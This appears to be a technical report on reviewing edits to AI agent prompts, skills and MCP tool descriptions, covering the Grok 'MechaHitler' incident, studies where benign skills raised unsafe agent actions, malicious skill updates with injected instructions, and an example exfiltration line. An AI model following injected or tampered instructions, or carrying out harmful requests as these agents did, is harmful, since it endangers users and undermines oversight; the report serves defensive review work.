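runs per version = 7.85 × (p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)) ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two success rates. That comes to about 3,800 runs of each version. Using the same tasks for both versions lowers the number, but a few hundred runs could easily miss the drop. Anthropic doesn't report how many tasks it used, and with many evaluations, one of them may show a drop by chance. The drop on both models makes chance a less likely explanation.

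Anthropic said it would tighten its controls on changes to Claude Code's system prompt. It would run a broad set of evaluations on each model for every change and keep measuring the effect of individual lines. Changes meant for one model would apply only to that model. Any change that might make the model less capable would get a longer trial and a gradual release.

The same report describes a caching bug that erased the model's earlier reasoning on every turn once a session had been idle for an hour. When Anthropic later tested its automated code reviewer on the faulty change, Opus 4.7 found the bug but Opus 4.6 didn't. Because the fault was in program code, this result is no evidence that a judge would have objected to the length limits.

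### Grok in May and July 2025

Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI, answers posts on the social network X. Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* describes how, in May 2025, it began raising claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions, including one about a baseball player's salary. In a statement reprinted by VentureBeat, xAI blamed an unauthorised change to the bot's prompt on May 14, which directed it to give a specific response on a political topic. Whoever made the change had bypassed the company's review process. xAI promised to publish its prompts, stop employees from changing them without review, and monitor Grok around the clock.

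xAI didn't publish the wording, but a judge would probably have flagged a directive about one political topic in the prompt of a general chatbot. The change never reached a reviewer. A program that compared the live prompt with the approved copy would have revealed it.

The July incident is harder to explain because xAI changed Grok's instructions in two ways at about the same time. Just after the July 4 weekend, Fortune (2025) reported that the published prompt now included instructions to assume that subjective viewpoints from the media were biased, and not to avoid "politically incorrect" views if Grok could substantiate them. Grok then posted antisemitic comments and called itself "MechaHitler". Czopek (2025), in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*, suggests that xAI's instructions probably contributed.

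xAI (2025) gave a different cause. On the night of July 7, an update to the surrounding software accidentally added a set of old instructions to the ones Grok was using. They stayed active for 16 hours. xAI's staff removed lines and reran the system to find the ones responsible, and identified three:

- a statement that Grok was "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct"
- an instruction to understand the tone, context and language of a post and reflect them in the reply
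- an instruction to reply like a human, keep the reply engaging and avoid repeating the post

A reader might well have questioned the line about offending people, while the other two would look normal in a style guide. But some of the X posts Grok was answering were extremist, and xAI found that the instruction about tone led Grok to go along with them.

The timing doesn't show which change caused the problem, because xAI also removed the published directive on July 8, according to NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025). xAI's experiments with individual lines are better evidence, but its account includes no figures for them. The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers* reports that xAI restored a prompt allowing politically incorrect answers on July 15, so the company apparently didn't consider that wording dangerous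 by itself.

xAI describes testing Grok's prompt against many kinds of X user before a release. Such tests protect users only if they cover the complete text that reaches the model, including anything other software adds.

Outsiders can also compare versions when prompts are published. The Decoder reports that the New York Times asked Grok the same 41 political questions under successive prompts. By July 11, more than half of the answers had moved to the right, although Grok still leaned left on social topics such as abortion.

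### What happens when developers revise a skill

These incidents became public because something went wrong, so they don't show how often an ordinary edit changes behaviour. *Agent Skill Evolution* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) studied 2,608 real revisions of agent skills. The researchers selected rules that name a command, file path or identifier, because a program can check whether a model follows them. For each rule, a language model wrote a request that required the rule but didn't mention it. The researchers then tested 21 models on the same request with either the old or the new version of the skill.

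| Revision | Change in how often models followed the rule |
|---|---|
| Adds the rule | +41 points (average of 16 open models) |
| Deletes the rule | −27 to −33 points (8 models) |
| Deletes a duplicate of the rule | −12 points (27 rules) |
| Changes only prose or examples elsewhere | +1.7 points (4 models) |

The last row suggests that not every small edit disrupts an agent. In the third row, however, models followed a rule less often after its duplicate was deleted, even though this is ordinary tidying that a judge comparing meanings would approve. This result is exploratory and comes from few cases, but a company could easily check it on its own texts.

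The effect was smaller when models worked as agents. In 80 tasks where four agents could run commands, the new version raised how often they took the required action by 23 points. When the agents had to decide for themselves whether to open the skill, as they do in real products, the gain fell to 12 points. A test that pastes the whole skill into the prompt can therefore overstate an edit's effect.

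The study leaves out many of the edits that matter most to a reviewer. It includes few prohibitions, conditional rules or limits on permission, because a simple program can't check them. The refund rule, with its exception for duplicate charges, is a conditional rule of this kind.

### Harmless skills that lead to unsafe actions

Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Can Benign Skills Induce Misaligned Behavior in LLM Agents?*, gave agents skills that contained only legitimate procedures, then sent them harmful requests. In one example, a user asked a household robot agent to microwave a cellphone. Without the skill, which gave general guidance on using appliances, the agent recognised the hazard and refused. With the skill, it still recognised the hazard but microwaved the phone anyway.

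The researchers tested five models on three sets of tasks and counted how often an agent took at least one action that broke the safety rules. The table shows the average results.

| Text given to the agent | Harmful requests with an unsafe action |
|---|---|
| No skill | 43.1% |
| Unrelated text of the same length | 39.1% |
| Randomly chosen harmless skills | 43.4% |
| Harmless skills suited to the task | 53.4% |

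The increase seems to come from the relevant procedures in the skills. When Zhang and colleagues removed the procedures and kept the descriptions, one model's unsafe rate fell by 8 to 19 points, depending on the task set. The extra length can't explain the increase, since unrelated text slightly lowered the unsafe rate.

The skills also raised success on harmless tasks by 10.3 points, so a company that tested only ordinary requests would see an improvement. To show this, Zhang and colleagues had a model revise the skills over 100 steps, using feedback from harmless tasks alone. Success on those tasks rose by another 9.6 points, and the unsafe rate rose by 4.9 points. Every final set of skills was less safe than its starting set.

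"Misaligned" is a strong word for agents that were carrying out a user's harmful requests and did so more effectively with better instructions. All five models were also small or inexpensive. Even so, the result means that a judge could correctly find no harmful instruction in a skill that still makes the agent less safe.

### Updated tools

An accurate, helpful edit to a tool description can also make an agent perform worse. *MCPEvol-Bench* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that had to find morning trains from Beijing to Shanghai. The ticket tool accepted either city names or station codes, and the agent used the city names and found every train. After an update to the parameter's description mentioned that another tool could look up the codes, the agent looked up one code for each city and searched only between those two stations, so it missed other trains. Its score fell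 from full marks to 5 out of 10.

Liu and colleagues ran 12 models on 201 tasks involving 123 tool servers. Claude Opus 4.5 then updated the servers in up to five rounds, with instructions to keep their original functions working, and the models attempted the tasks again. Another model graded the results out of 10.

| Model | Original servers | After five updates | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 7.23 | 6.24 | −13.7% |
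| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 7.22 | 6.18 | −14.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 7.15 | 6.77 | −5.3% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 5.05 | 5.16 | +2.2% |

Adding a tool did the most damage, at 0.96 points, and updating a tool's description cost 0.81. Removing a tool cost only 0.13.

The study probably exaggerates how much updates hurt, because the researchers wrote the tasks for the original servers and kept only those that agents could solve there. A check on real servers also suggests that agents do best on the version for which the tasks were designed. GPT-5.4 scored 7.56 on current versions and 6.63 on historical ones. Liu and colleagues take this as confirmation that updates cause trouble, but the lower score was on the older software. The train example still shows that a true statement in a description can lead an agent to choose a worse approach.

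### Edits that the executor ignores

Running a changed text can also make a significant edit look harmless. In *Small Edits, Big Consequences*, Ismailov and Asanova (2025) reversed key words in 50 well-known programming exercises, for instance by changing "max" to "min". They had six models from mid-2025 write programs for the altered exercises, then ran those programs on the tests for the original versions. If a program still passed, the model had probably ignored the edit.

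Failing the original tests is the sign that a model responded to the change, and only 54 percent of the programs failed them. That figure may be too high, because models also failed about 8 to 15 percent of the unaltered exercises. It could also be too low, because some of the altered words may not have affected the answer. Models with extended reasoning did no better.

The original exercises were probably in the models' training data, and familiar function names prompted the models to produce the usual solution. When the researchers replaced the names with a neutral one, the share of programs that still passed fell from 46 to 34 percent. A company's refund policy is less well known, so an assistant is less likely to rely on a memorised version.

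Asking a model how it would respond to an edit is a poor substitute for running the model on the edited text. In the same experiment, the models' explanations often changed considerably while their programs still solved the old exercise.

If the model that currently executes the specification ignores a harmful edit, the edit will pass a before-and-after test, but a later model that follows the text more closely may act on it.

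### How to compare two versions

A before-and-after test of a refund assistant has four steps:

1. Choose a fixed set of test conversations.
2. Run the old and new instructions on each conversation several times, with the same model, settings and tools.
3. Compare how often each kind of behaviour occurs.
4. If the behaviour differs, undo the edits one at a time to find the cause.

The conversations should include cases that the edit directly affects, such as a request for a $300 refund if the limit has risen from $200 to $500. They should also include unrelated tasks, since Anthropic found its problem only with a broader set. Attempts at misuse should be included too, since Zhang and colleagues' skills looked like an improvement when tested on harmless tasks. Choosing only conversations that the old version handles well would bias the test against the new one.

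Repeated runs separate the edit's effect from random variation. Suppose the new wording is meant only to make replies friendlier. Under the old instructions, the assistant sends 196 of 200 large refunds to a manager (98 percent), and under the new ones it sends 184 of 200 (92 percent). If the 400 runs are independent, the margin of error on the difference is

1.96 × √(0.98 × 0.02 ÷ 200 + 0.92 × 0.08 ÷ 200) = 0.042

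The drop is therefore 6 points, give or take about 4, and is unlikely to be due to chance. Running 20 conversations ten times each would give weaker evidence than running 200 different ones.

The tester should look at individual conversations as well as averages, because an average shows only the net change. In Zhang and colleagues' results for one model, 50 requests went from safe to unsafe when the agent had skills and 11 went the other way, for a net rise of 12 points.

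A faulty scoring program can also distort the comparison. When Wang and colleagues had people check a sample of answers, they found that their program had accepted 79 percent of the correct answers written with the old skill but only 65 percent of those written with the new one. The program therefore understated the benefit of the added rules. A company should have people grade a sample from each version.

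Counting refunds sent to a manager won't reveal changes that nobody thought to count. *What's the Difference?* (Hedderich, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that searches two sets of outputs for words and phrases that are systematically more common in one. It found, for example, that changing a fictional doctor's surname greatly altered how often a model made the doctor a man. In a test with a known answer, the doctor was male in 50 percent of one set of stories and 80 percent of the other. The paper's preferred search method missed the difference with 10 stories in each set and found it with 50. When the second set had 60 percent male doctors, the method missed the difference altogether. A tool like this can help suggest what to count, but it can't show that two versions behave the same.

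Someone then has to decide which differences the author intended. Project histories are often little help. Tafreshipour and colleagues found in 2024 that developers mentioned only 21.9 percent of prompt changes in the notes saved with them, and some of those notes were just "Update prompts". If authors write down the expected effect before testing, unexpected effects are much easier to recognise.

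### Finding the edit responsible

Suppose the friendlier version contains three edits: a new greeting, a length limit and a moved exception. The tester makes three copies of the new instructions, each with one edit undone. If the assistant goes back to sending 98 percent of large refunds to a manager only in the copy without the length limit, the length limit probably caused the change.

Undoing edits one at a time can miss a problem that two edits each cause, because undoing either one leaves the other in place. Adding each edit separately to the old version also helps, although it can miss a problem that appears only when edits are combined. Anthropic reports that its length limits hurt coding quality in combination with other prompt changes, so adding them alone to an older prompt might have shown less harm.

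With four small models, Wang and colleagues found that adding only the new rule to the old skill produced about two-thirds of the full revision's effect, while removing it from the new skill eliminated only about half. Other lines in the revised skill presumably gave some of the same information. Testing three edits by adding and removing each one alone requires eight versions, including the complete old and new texts. At 200 conversations each, that is 1,600 runs.

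Testing many edits will also flag some harmless ones. If a tester checks 20 harmless edits at the 5 percent significance level, the chance that at least one looks harmful is about 64 percent. The tester should retest any flagged edit on conversations not used in the first search.

### What a clean test can't rule out

A test can reveal a fault only if it includes a situation that triggers it. If a fault appears in one conversation in a thousand, 200 randomly chosen conversations have only an 18 percent chance of including it, and reaching a 95 percent chance takes about 3,000. Testers can improve the odds by writing conversations around the edited rule, but only if they can guess what triggers the fault. Wang and colleagues estimate that only about a quarter of later changes to the relevant files needed the rule that a revision had added, so even a sample of relevant work may seldom test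 an edit.

An attacker can make the trigger even rarer. A line that sends only one named supplier's invoices to an outside server will pass every test that doesn't mention that supplier, but a person or model reading the text could spot it at once. Passing the tests therefore doesn't justify skipping the reading.

The cost of testing depends on the executor. A company may be able to afford a thousand short support conversations for every edit, but a coding agent can work for hours on one task. Many companies will have to reserve large tests for important changes. A gradual release gathers more evidence, but it exposes real customers to the faults. Zhang and colleagues also tried a checker that reviews each action before an agent carries it out. It reduced one model's unsafe rate by 24 to 46 points, depending on the task set, but also lowered success on harmless tasks by 3 to 8 points.

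The result also depends on the executor. In Wang and colleagues' simplest test, added rules affected all 21 models by similar amounts, which suggests that some effects carry over between models. The agents differed more, with gains from 16 to 36 points on the same tasks. The same tool updates lowered Claude Sonnet 4.6's performance nearly three times as much as Claude Opus 4.6's.

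## Setting thresholds and ordering the checks

Few companies can have a manager read every edit or run thousands of test conversations on each one. The best way to divide the work between programs, a language-model judge and people depends on how many changes arrive, how rare harmful ones are and how serious each kind of mistake is.

### How often specifications change

By August 2026, 8,900 servers in the public MCP registry had published more than one version. Kraishan found that 51.1 percent of them had changed the description, software packages or network address they advertise. For 40.6 percent, at least one change was silent, meaning the identifiers stayed the same while a description or destination changed. Servers that changed typically did so first on the day they appeared. The registry doesn't store tool definitions, so these figures leave out the text that agents read.

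*Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly* reports less change. Over 89 days, about 75 percent of servers had no changes to their registry entries, and the 5 percent with the most changes accounted for 61 percent of the total. The figures differ partly because the census covers only servers with several versions, which make up 41 percent of the registry. Even so, about 39 descriptions changed each day across the roughly 19,000 servers listed.

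Rechecking only the 5 percent of servers that had changed most would save effort, but in the 89-day study it would have caught only about a fifth of the known servers whose descriptions later changed, because few servers had any earlier description changes to rank them by. The study recommends rechecking a description whenever its hash changes and rereading the whole catalogue at regular intervals. A monthly sweep would cover about 630 descriptions a day.

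In *SchemaCaps*, Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee (2026) installed 604 releases of 39 MCP server packages and compared each release with the next one in their sample. They counted 2,004 cases in which an existing tool's description or input schema had changed. Only 109 of these were in the official reference servers. The third-party servers, chosen for their popularity, averaged about eight changed tools per comparison.

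Huang and colleagues found that 83.1 percent of successive changes to skills came within a week of each other, so a review that takes a week will often finish after the next edit has arrived. About half of the changes were meant to improve something that already worked. In a separate classification by what each change did to the text, 13 percent simplified the skill or removed material, and for these a judge has to tell tidying from a dangerous deletion.

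### What rare harm does to precision

Nobody knows what share of these changes is harmful. Suppose a company receives 10,000 changes, and its judge has 84.2 percent recall and a 9.4 percent false alarm rate, as Claude Opus 5 did when searching for planted harness tampering.

| Harmful changes in 10,000 | Caught | Missed | Benign changes flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8.4 | 1.6 | 939 | 0.9% |
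| 100 | 84.2 | 15.8 | 931 | 8.3% |
| 1,000 | 842 | 158 | 846 | 49.9% |

If 10 of the changes are harmful, a person has to read about 947 flagged changes to find 8 of them. Perfect recall would barely help, since precision would still be only 1.1 percent. Cutting the false alarm rate to 1 percent would raise precision to 7.8 percent.

The 9.4 percent may be too pessimistic for ordinary edits, because it comes from benign twins written to resemble harmful ones. But any judge's precision falls when harm is rare. In *Impact Is Not Invalidation* (Anand, 2026), models judged whether statements about a program were still true after a code change. The cheapest model's precision was 79 percent on a test set where a quarter of the statements had become false, but fell to 17 percent when adjusted to the natural share of 1.8 percent.

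Judging each edit separately adds false alarms. If errors are independent, the chance that a change with five benign edits gets at least one flag is

1 − (1 − 0.094)⁵ = 0.39

or 39 percent. With ten edits it is 63 percent. Errors within one change probably aren't independent, so the real figures may be lower. Separate verdicts are still useful, because the company can show a person only the flagged edits, which makes each false alarm cheaper to clear.

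### Setting the threshold from the costs

A judge with 0.9 percent precision can still be worth using. If p is the probability that a change is harmful, flagging it makes sense when

p × cost of a miss > (1 − p) × cost of a false alarm

which gives a threshold for p:

threshold = cost of a false alarm ÷ (cost of a false alarm + cost of a miss)

Suppose a false alarm costs $10 of a reviewer's time. If 10 of 10,000 changes are harmful, a flagged change has a 0.9 percent chance of being harmful, and an approved change has about a 0.017 percent chance (1.6 of 9,053).

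| Cost of a miss | Threshold | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| $500 | 2% | Even flagged changes aren't worth reading |
| $5,000 | 0.2% | Read the flagged changes and accept the approvals |
| $100,000 | 0.01% | A person should read every change |

In the middle case, reading the flagged changes costs about $9,500 and prevents about $42,000 in losses. Reading the approved ones as well would cost another $90,500 and prevent about $7,900. One company can have texts in all three rows, such as a greeting, a refund policy and a tool that handles bank details, so it shouldn't use one threshold for all of them. The calculation also assumes that the person catches every harmful change among the flags, which is optimistic when more than 99 in 100 flagged changes are harmless.

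Some judges return a score instead of a yes or no. A score of 5 percent needn't mean that 5 in 100 such changes are harmful, so the company should choose the cut-off by testing. It can run the judge on planted edits and benign ones, try several cut-offs and keep the one with the lowest

cost per change = base rate × miss rate × cost of a miss + (1 − base rate) × false alarm rate × cost of a false alarm

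The base rate has to be the company's own estimate, not the share of harmful edits in the test set.

The cut-off needs to be set again whenever the model changes. *MCPShield* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests a system that uses a language model to judge whether MCP servers are safe. The system wrongly flagged 2.35 percent of benign servers with GPT-4o-mini and 29.41 percent with Qwen3-235B. With MiniMax-M2, the rate varied from 0 to 23.5 percent over five runs. The paper's summary describes the system as avoiding false positives, which is untrue with Qwen.

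### An order for the checks

The cheap and exact checks should come first, so that the judge and the person receive fewer changes and know where to look:

1. Hash the new text and compare it with the approved copy.
2. List the edits with a program.
3. Route each edit by what it touches.
4. Ask the judge specific questions.
5. Run behavioural tests.
6. Send the remaining cases to a person.

If a check breaks down or gives no clear answer, the change should go to a stricter check.

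### Hashing and pinning

Checking whether anything has changed takes very little computation with a hash. The hash should cover everything the executor can read, including parameter descriptions and a skill's reference files. Ameur and colleagues note that one scanner, mcp-scan, pinned only a tool's description, so it would have missed an edit to the input schema. They also examined eight MCP clients and scanners. None was known to ask for new approval when a tool began to accept more kinds of input, though they couldn't determine whether two of them did.

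Pinning means the executor keeps using the approved text until the new one passes review. This is easy for a refund policy, because the company has the old copy, but harder for a remote tool, because its operator may already have changed the software behind the description. Ameur and colleagues built a program that sits between the agent and the server, hides a changed tool from the model and refuses calls to it until someone approves the new version. The slower the review, the longer the agent has to work without the tool.

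Bhatt and colleagues propose that the tool's provider also sign each definition. The signature stops impostors by showing who issued the text, but a provider who turns malicious can still sign a poisoned version. In their scheme, the user must therefore approve the definition again whenever the version number rises or the content changes under the same number.

In the 89-day registry study, a scanner removed surrounding spaces before hashing a description, but a later check didn't, so 34 of the 781 changes the check reported weren't real. The study also found 747 verdicts on descriptions that were no longer published. In 379 of these, the text was already out of date when the scanner judged it, because the scanner was using an old copy of the registry. Storing each verdict with the hash of the exact text judged, and refusing to deploy any other text, guards against relying on outdated verdicts.

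### Listing and routing the edits

A program can list every altered word, whereas models often overlook deletions. It can then sort the edits by looking for amounts, addresses, tool names and words such as "must" and "except". A company with a refund assistant might use these routes:

| What the edit touches | Where it goes |
|---|---|
| Spelling or layout only | Judge |
| An amount, an exception, or a word such as "must" or "not" | Judge, then behavioural tests |
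| A recipient, web address, tool or permission | Judge, then a person |
| The publisher of a tool, or the host it runs on | A person |

The last row follows Kraishan's recommendation that a move to a different host should require fresh consent. Most such moves are probably routine, but neither the registry nor the client can distinguish a migration from a takeover. The program should route each edit separately, because one update often combines different kinds of edits. Liu and colleagues found that MCP servers often change a tool's description and its parameters together.

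The routing program can also clear some changes without a judge. Suppose it clears 9,000 of the 10,000 changes and sends the other 1,000 to the judge, including 9 of the 10 harmful ones. The judge then catches 7.6 harmful changes and wrongly flags 93 benign ones. Precision rises from 0.9 to 7.5 percent, and a person reads about 100 changes instead of 947. But the number of harmful changes missed rises from 1.6 to 2.4, because the program clears one and the judge misses 1.4 of the other nine.

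Anand's experiment on code gives some idea of how well a program can narrow the search. The tool records which lines of a program each test runs and selects the tests that a change could affect. It selected 131 of the 151 statements that had become false, but also 185 true ones. Knowing what an edit could affect is therefore a good basis for deciding what to check, but not for judging whether the edit is benign.

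The role a word plays also matters. *Skill Drift Is Contract Violation* (2026) describes a checker for outdated skills. It first sets aside version numbers and addresses that appear only in comments, badges or examples, because its looser text matching would otherwise raise false alarms on them. In a prompt, though, an example can teach the executor what to do, so edits to examples should still go to the judge.

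The author's label for a change is a poor basis for deciding how much review it gets. Huang and colleagues examined 876 skill changes meant to improve security. Cisco's scanner reported fewer serious risks after 15.2 percent of them and more after 12.5 percent. The scanner may have missed real improvements, but labeling a change a "security fix" does not justify a lighter review.

### Similarity thresholds

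Another way to route changes that takes little compute is to use a similarity score. Badhe, Chung and Tiwari (2026), in *Agent Skill Security*, tested a system called EvolutionGuard on 100 benign and 100 malicious updates to real skills. EvolutionGuard compares the old and new publisher, version number, permissions, tools and dependencies. It then computes the embedding similarity of the old and new instructions and flags the update if the score is below a threshold.

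| Threshold | Malicious updates caught | Benign updates flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 100 of 100 | 37 of 100 |
| 0.75 | 100 of 100 | 12 of 100 |
| 0.70 | 100 of 100 | 5 of 100 |
| 0.65 | 100 of 100 | 2 of 100 |

In the table, lowering the threshold removes false alarms without missing any malicious updates, but only 20 of those updates test the threshold. Exact comparisons caught the other 80 without the similarity score. The 20 contained injected instructions, and the most similar of them scored only 0.46, so every threshold in the table caught them all. With so few cases, the 95 percent interval for the miss rate on such attacks still reaches 16 percent.

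None of the 20 was the kind of small edit that similarity scores tend to miss, such as "must" becoming "should". EvolutionGuard is therefore good evidence for comparing permissions and publishers exactly and for sending heavy rewrites to closer review, but not for approving a change because its similarity score is high.

### Asking about one obligation at a time

In Anand's experiment, each statement was a software test that had passed before a change, and it had become false if the same test failed afterwards. Five models answered either a general question (did the change preserve the program's behaviour?) or a specific one (does this statement still hold?). The table gives the precision of their flags on a set where 25 percent of the statements had become false.

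| Model | General question | Specific question |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 29.1% | 79.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 32.9% | 81.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 32.1% | 70.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 32.2% | 95.2% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 30.9% | 97.4% |

The gap seems to have little to do with the text of the statement, which came with the specific question. When Anand gave two of the models that text with the general question, precision rose by less than 2 points.

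The comparison is somewhat unfair because it scores answers to the general question against a narrower one. One change in the test removed a check from a function. A model that said behaviour had changed was right, but Anand counted this as a false alarm because the statement concerned a different function. The models may therefore have read the changes correctly and still scored low, since a correct answer to a broad question can be useless for a narrower decision. A policy reviewer has the same problem, because almost any legitimate update changes the policy's meaning somewhere.

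Anand also had a model rewrite the tests as ordinary sentences. Flash-Lite's precision on the specific question fell from 79 to 71 percent, still far above its result on the general question. The sentences described software, so a company should repeat the comparison on its own policies. Kaliutau's checklist reduced false approvals of reworded passages, which also suggests that specific questions work better.

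For the refund policy, a specific question might be "After this change, does a manager still have to approve a $300 refund for a broken lamp?" The company can write one such question for each rule on its list of the policy's obligations, limits and exceptions. The judge should answer these questions before it receives the author's description.

A judge that answers specific questions can still miss changes. Flash-Lite missed 28 percent of the statements that had become false, and the published figures imply that Opus 5 missed about a quarter. Questions about existing rules also can't reveal a new one, such as an added instruction to send customers' details to an outside server, so the judge should also list everything the new text requires or permits that the old text didn't.

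Each added question also raises the chance of a false alarm. Flash-Lite wrongly flagged 6.2 percent of true statements. At that rate, if errors were independent, a harmless change would fail at least one of 20 questions 72 percent of the time, compared with about 12 percent for Opus 5. Reviewers can use the diff to ask only about rules the edits could affect.

### Behavioural tests and human review

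Behavioural tests come after the judge because they cost more, and because the judge's list of altered rules suggests which conversations to test. *RADE* (2026), a framework for deploying language models safely, proposes a simple measure of how far an update changes a system's decisions:

drift = share of test requests for which the old and new versions choose different outcomes

An outcome is a type of decision, such as answering a request, refusing it or passing it to a person. An update may be meant to change decisions, so a high figure isn't necessarily bad, but the conversations whose outcomes changed are the ones to inspect. If an assistant still answers a question but now gives the wrong refund limit, the outcome is the same and the measure misses the error, so *RADE* recommends scoring correctness separately.

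The final human reviewer should receive the flagged edits, the full text of both versions, the questions the change failed, and the original request made by someone with authority. Otherwise, the reviewer has to repeat the judge's work.

Planting harmful edits in the queue measures the judge's misses far more efficiently than having someone read a random sample of its approvals, as long as a program removes the planted edits before anything goes live. In the example with 10 harmful changes, only 1.6 of the 9,053 approved changes are expected to be harmful, so a reviewer who reads 200 approvals has about a 3 percent chance of finding one.

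### Gradual drift

Suppose colleagues edit the refund rule three times:

- Approved version: "Refunds over $200 must be approved by a manager."
- First edit: "Refunds over $200 should be approved by a manager."
- Second edit: "Refunds over $200 should normally be approved by a manager."
- Third edit: "Refunds over $200 should normally be approved by a manager or a senior colleague."

A judge that compares each version with the one before might call every edit minor, even if three edits together turn a compulsory rule into a recommendation with an unstated exception and a wider group of approvers. Comparing the text after the third edit with the approved version lets the judge see the combined change.

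This can happen without any bad intent. *SKILL-KD* (2026) describes an agent that repeatedly revised its rule for extracting numbers from documents. Each revision was reasonable given the latest case, but the agent could no longer see which earlier cases the rule had been written for, so the rule increasingly fit only the most recent ones.

Small differences add up, so approving each update doesn't show that the whole sequence is acceptable. If ten updates each change the outcome of 1 percent of test requests, each passes a 2 percent limit, but together they may change up to 10 percent. Requiring that each version permit nothing the previous one forbade is stricter and avoids this problem, because the last version then permits nothing the first one forbade.

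To catch gradual drift, the judge needs the last fully reviewed version as well as the current one, and only another full review should replace that reference. If the judge's own approvals could replace it, the reference would drift along with the text. Zhou and colleagues apply the same principle to a tool's behaviour, comparing its recent actions with a fixed record of its early ones.

The total difference grows with every update, and a long comparison is harder to read. In *PRWeaver*, Wang, Cheng and Xie (2026) found that automated code reviewers caught far fewer attacks when they read many changes together than when they read them one at a time. A company should keep both comparisons and schedule a full review before the total difference becomes too long to follow.

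### When behaviour changes but the text doesn't

Everything so far starts with a change in the text, but a tool's behavior can also change while its description stays the same. *ProbeID* tracked 59 tools on 16 real MCP servers for eleven weeks, with every server pinned to a fixed version. The responses of seven tools changed. Three were weather tools with legitimate new content, and three changed after a reinstall. The seventh recommended documentation pages, and after 55 days its answers no longer matched the original ones at all. The researchers found no evidence of malice in any of the seven, but hashing the tool definitions would not have revealed any of these changes.

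Their remedy is to record a tool's responses to a fixed set of requests when the company approves it. A program later repeats a secret selection of those requests and compares the answers. In an experiment with deliberately altered tools, the check reduced the number of agent tasks that received wrong data from 15 to 9 out of 16. All the remaining errors came from two tools whose recorded requests never triggered the altered behaviour.

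The check also can't detect a tool that returns the right answer while copying the customer's data elsewhere. It can take up to 512 calls per tool, and a legitimate update may fail it until someone records new answers. It works best for tools that only read data, because repeating a request to a refund tool could issue real refunds.

### Rules that can be compared formally

Some rules are precise enough for a program to prove that an update grants nothing new. Written as logic, the old refund rule lets the assistant pay if

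amount ≤ 200, or the charge is a duplicate, or a manager has approved

and the new rule replaces 200 with 500. A solver, a program that searches for values satisfying a set of logical conditions, can look for a refund that the new rule allows and the old one forbids. Here it would return something like a $300 refund that isn't for a duplicate charge and has no manager's approval. If no such refund exists, the solver can prove that too, which no number of test conversations could do.

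Ameur and colleagues apply this idea to the input schemas of MCP tools. Desktop Commander, a server that runs commands on a user's computer, had a tool that accepted a command and a time limit. The next release also let the agent choose which shell (the program that interprets commands) would run the command. Every old request still worked, so an ordinary compatibility check would pass the update. But a safety rule written for one shell may not work in another, so the update gave the agent power that nobody had approved.

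One method checks whether the new schema accepts any value that the approved one didn't. If it can't tell, it asks the user. Of 580 updates that kept old requests working, 412 allowed new values for some input, and at least 76 of those affected something important, such as where data goes or how a command runs. On existing tools, the method would have asked for 645 new approvals, versus 1,197 for a rule that asks about every schema change.

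Even formal checks need testing. On 600 artificial updates, an early version of the method silently accepted 27 that widened what a tool could do. The corrected version accepted no such updates, but it still flagged 46 percent of the harmless ones for confirmation.

The method ignores descriptions. Of the 2,004 changed tools in the sample, 807 kept the same input schema. The method would not flag a change to any of their descriptions, so a judge still needs to check those changes.

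A solver can't check a prose specification directly because it needs a fixed list of possible requests and an exact meaning for every term, both of which a schema supplies. A refund policy doesn't settle whether a repeated subscription fee is a "duplicate charge", or how much freedom "should" leaves. Someone could translate the policy into logic first, but the solver would then prove facts about the translation, and an error in translating "should" would carry through to the proof. A proof about the text also wouldn't guarantee that the assistant follows it.

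A company can still enforce its strictest limits in code instead of prose. For example, the refund tool can reject any payment over $200 that lacks a manager's approval, unless the billing system confirms a duplicate charge. Bhatt and colleagues propose doing this with policy engines such as Cedar and Open Policy Agent, which check each tool call against explicit rules. Editing the assistant's prompt then can't raise the limit, and if someone changes the limit itself, a solver can compare the old and new rules.
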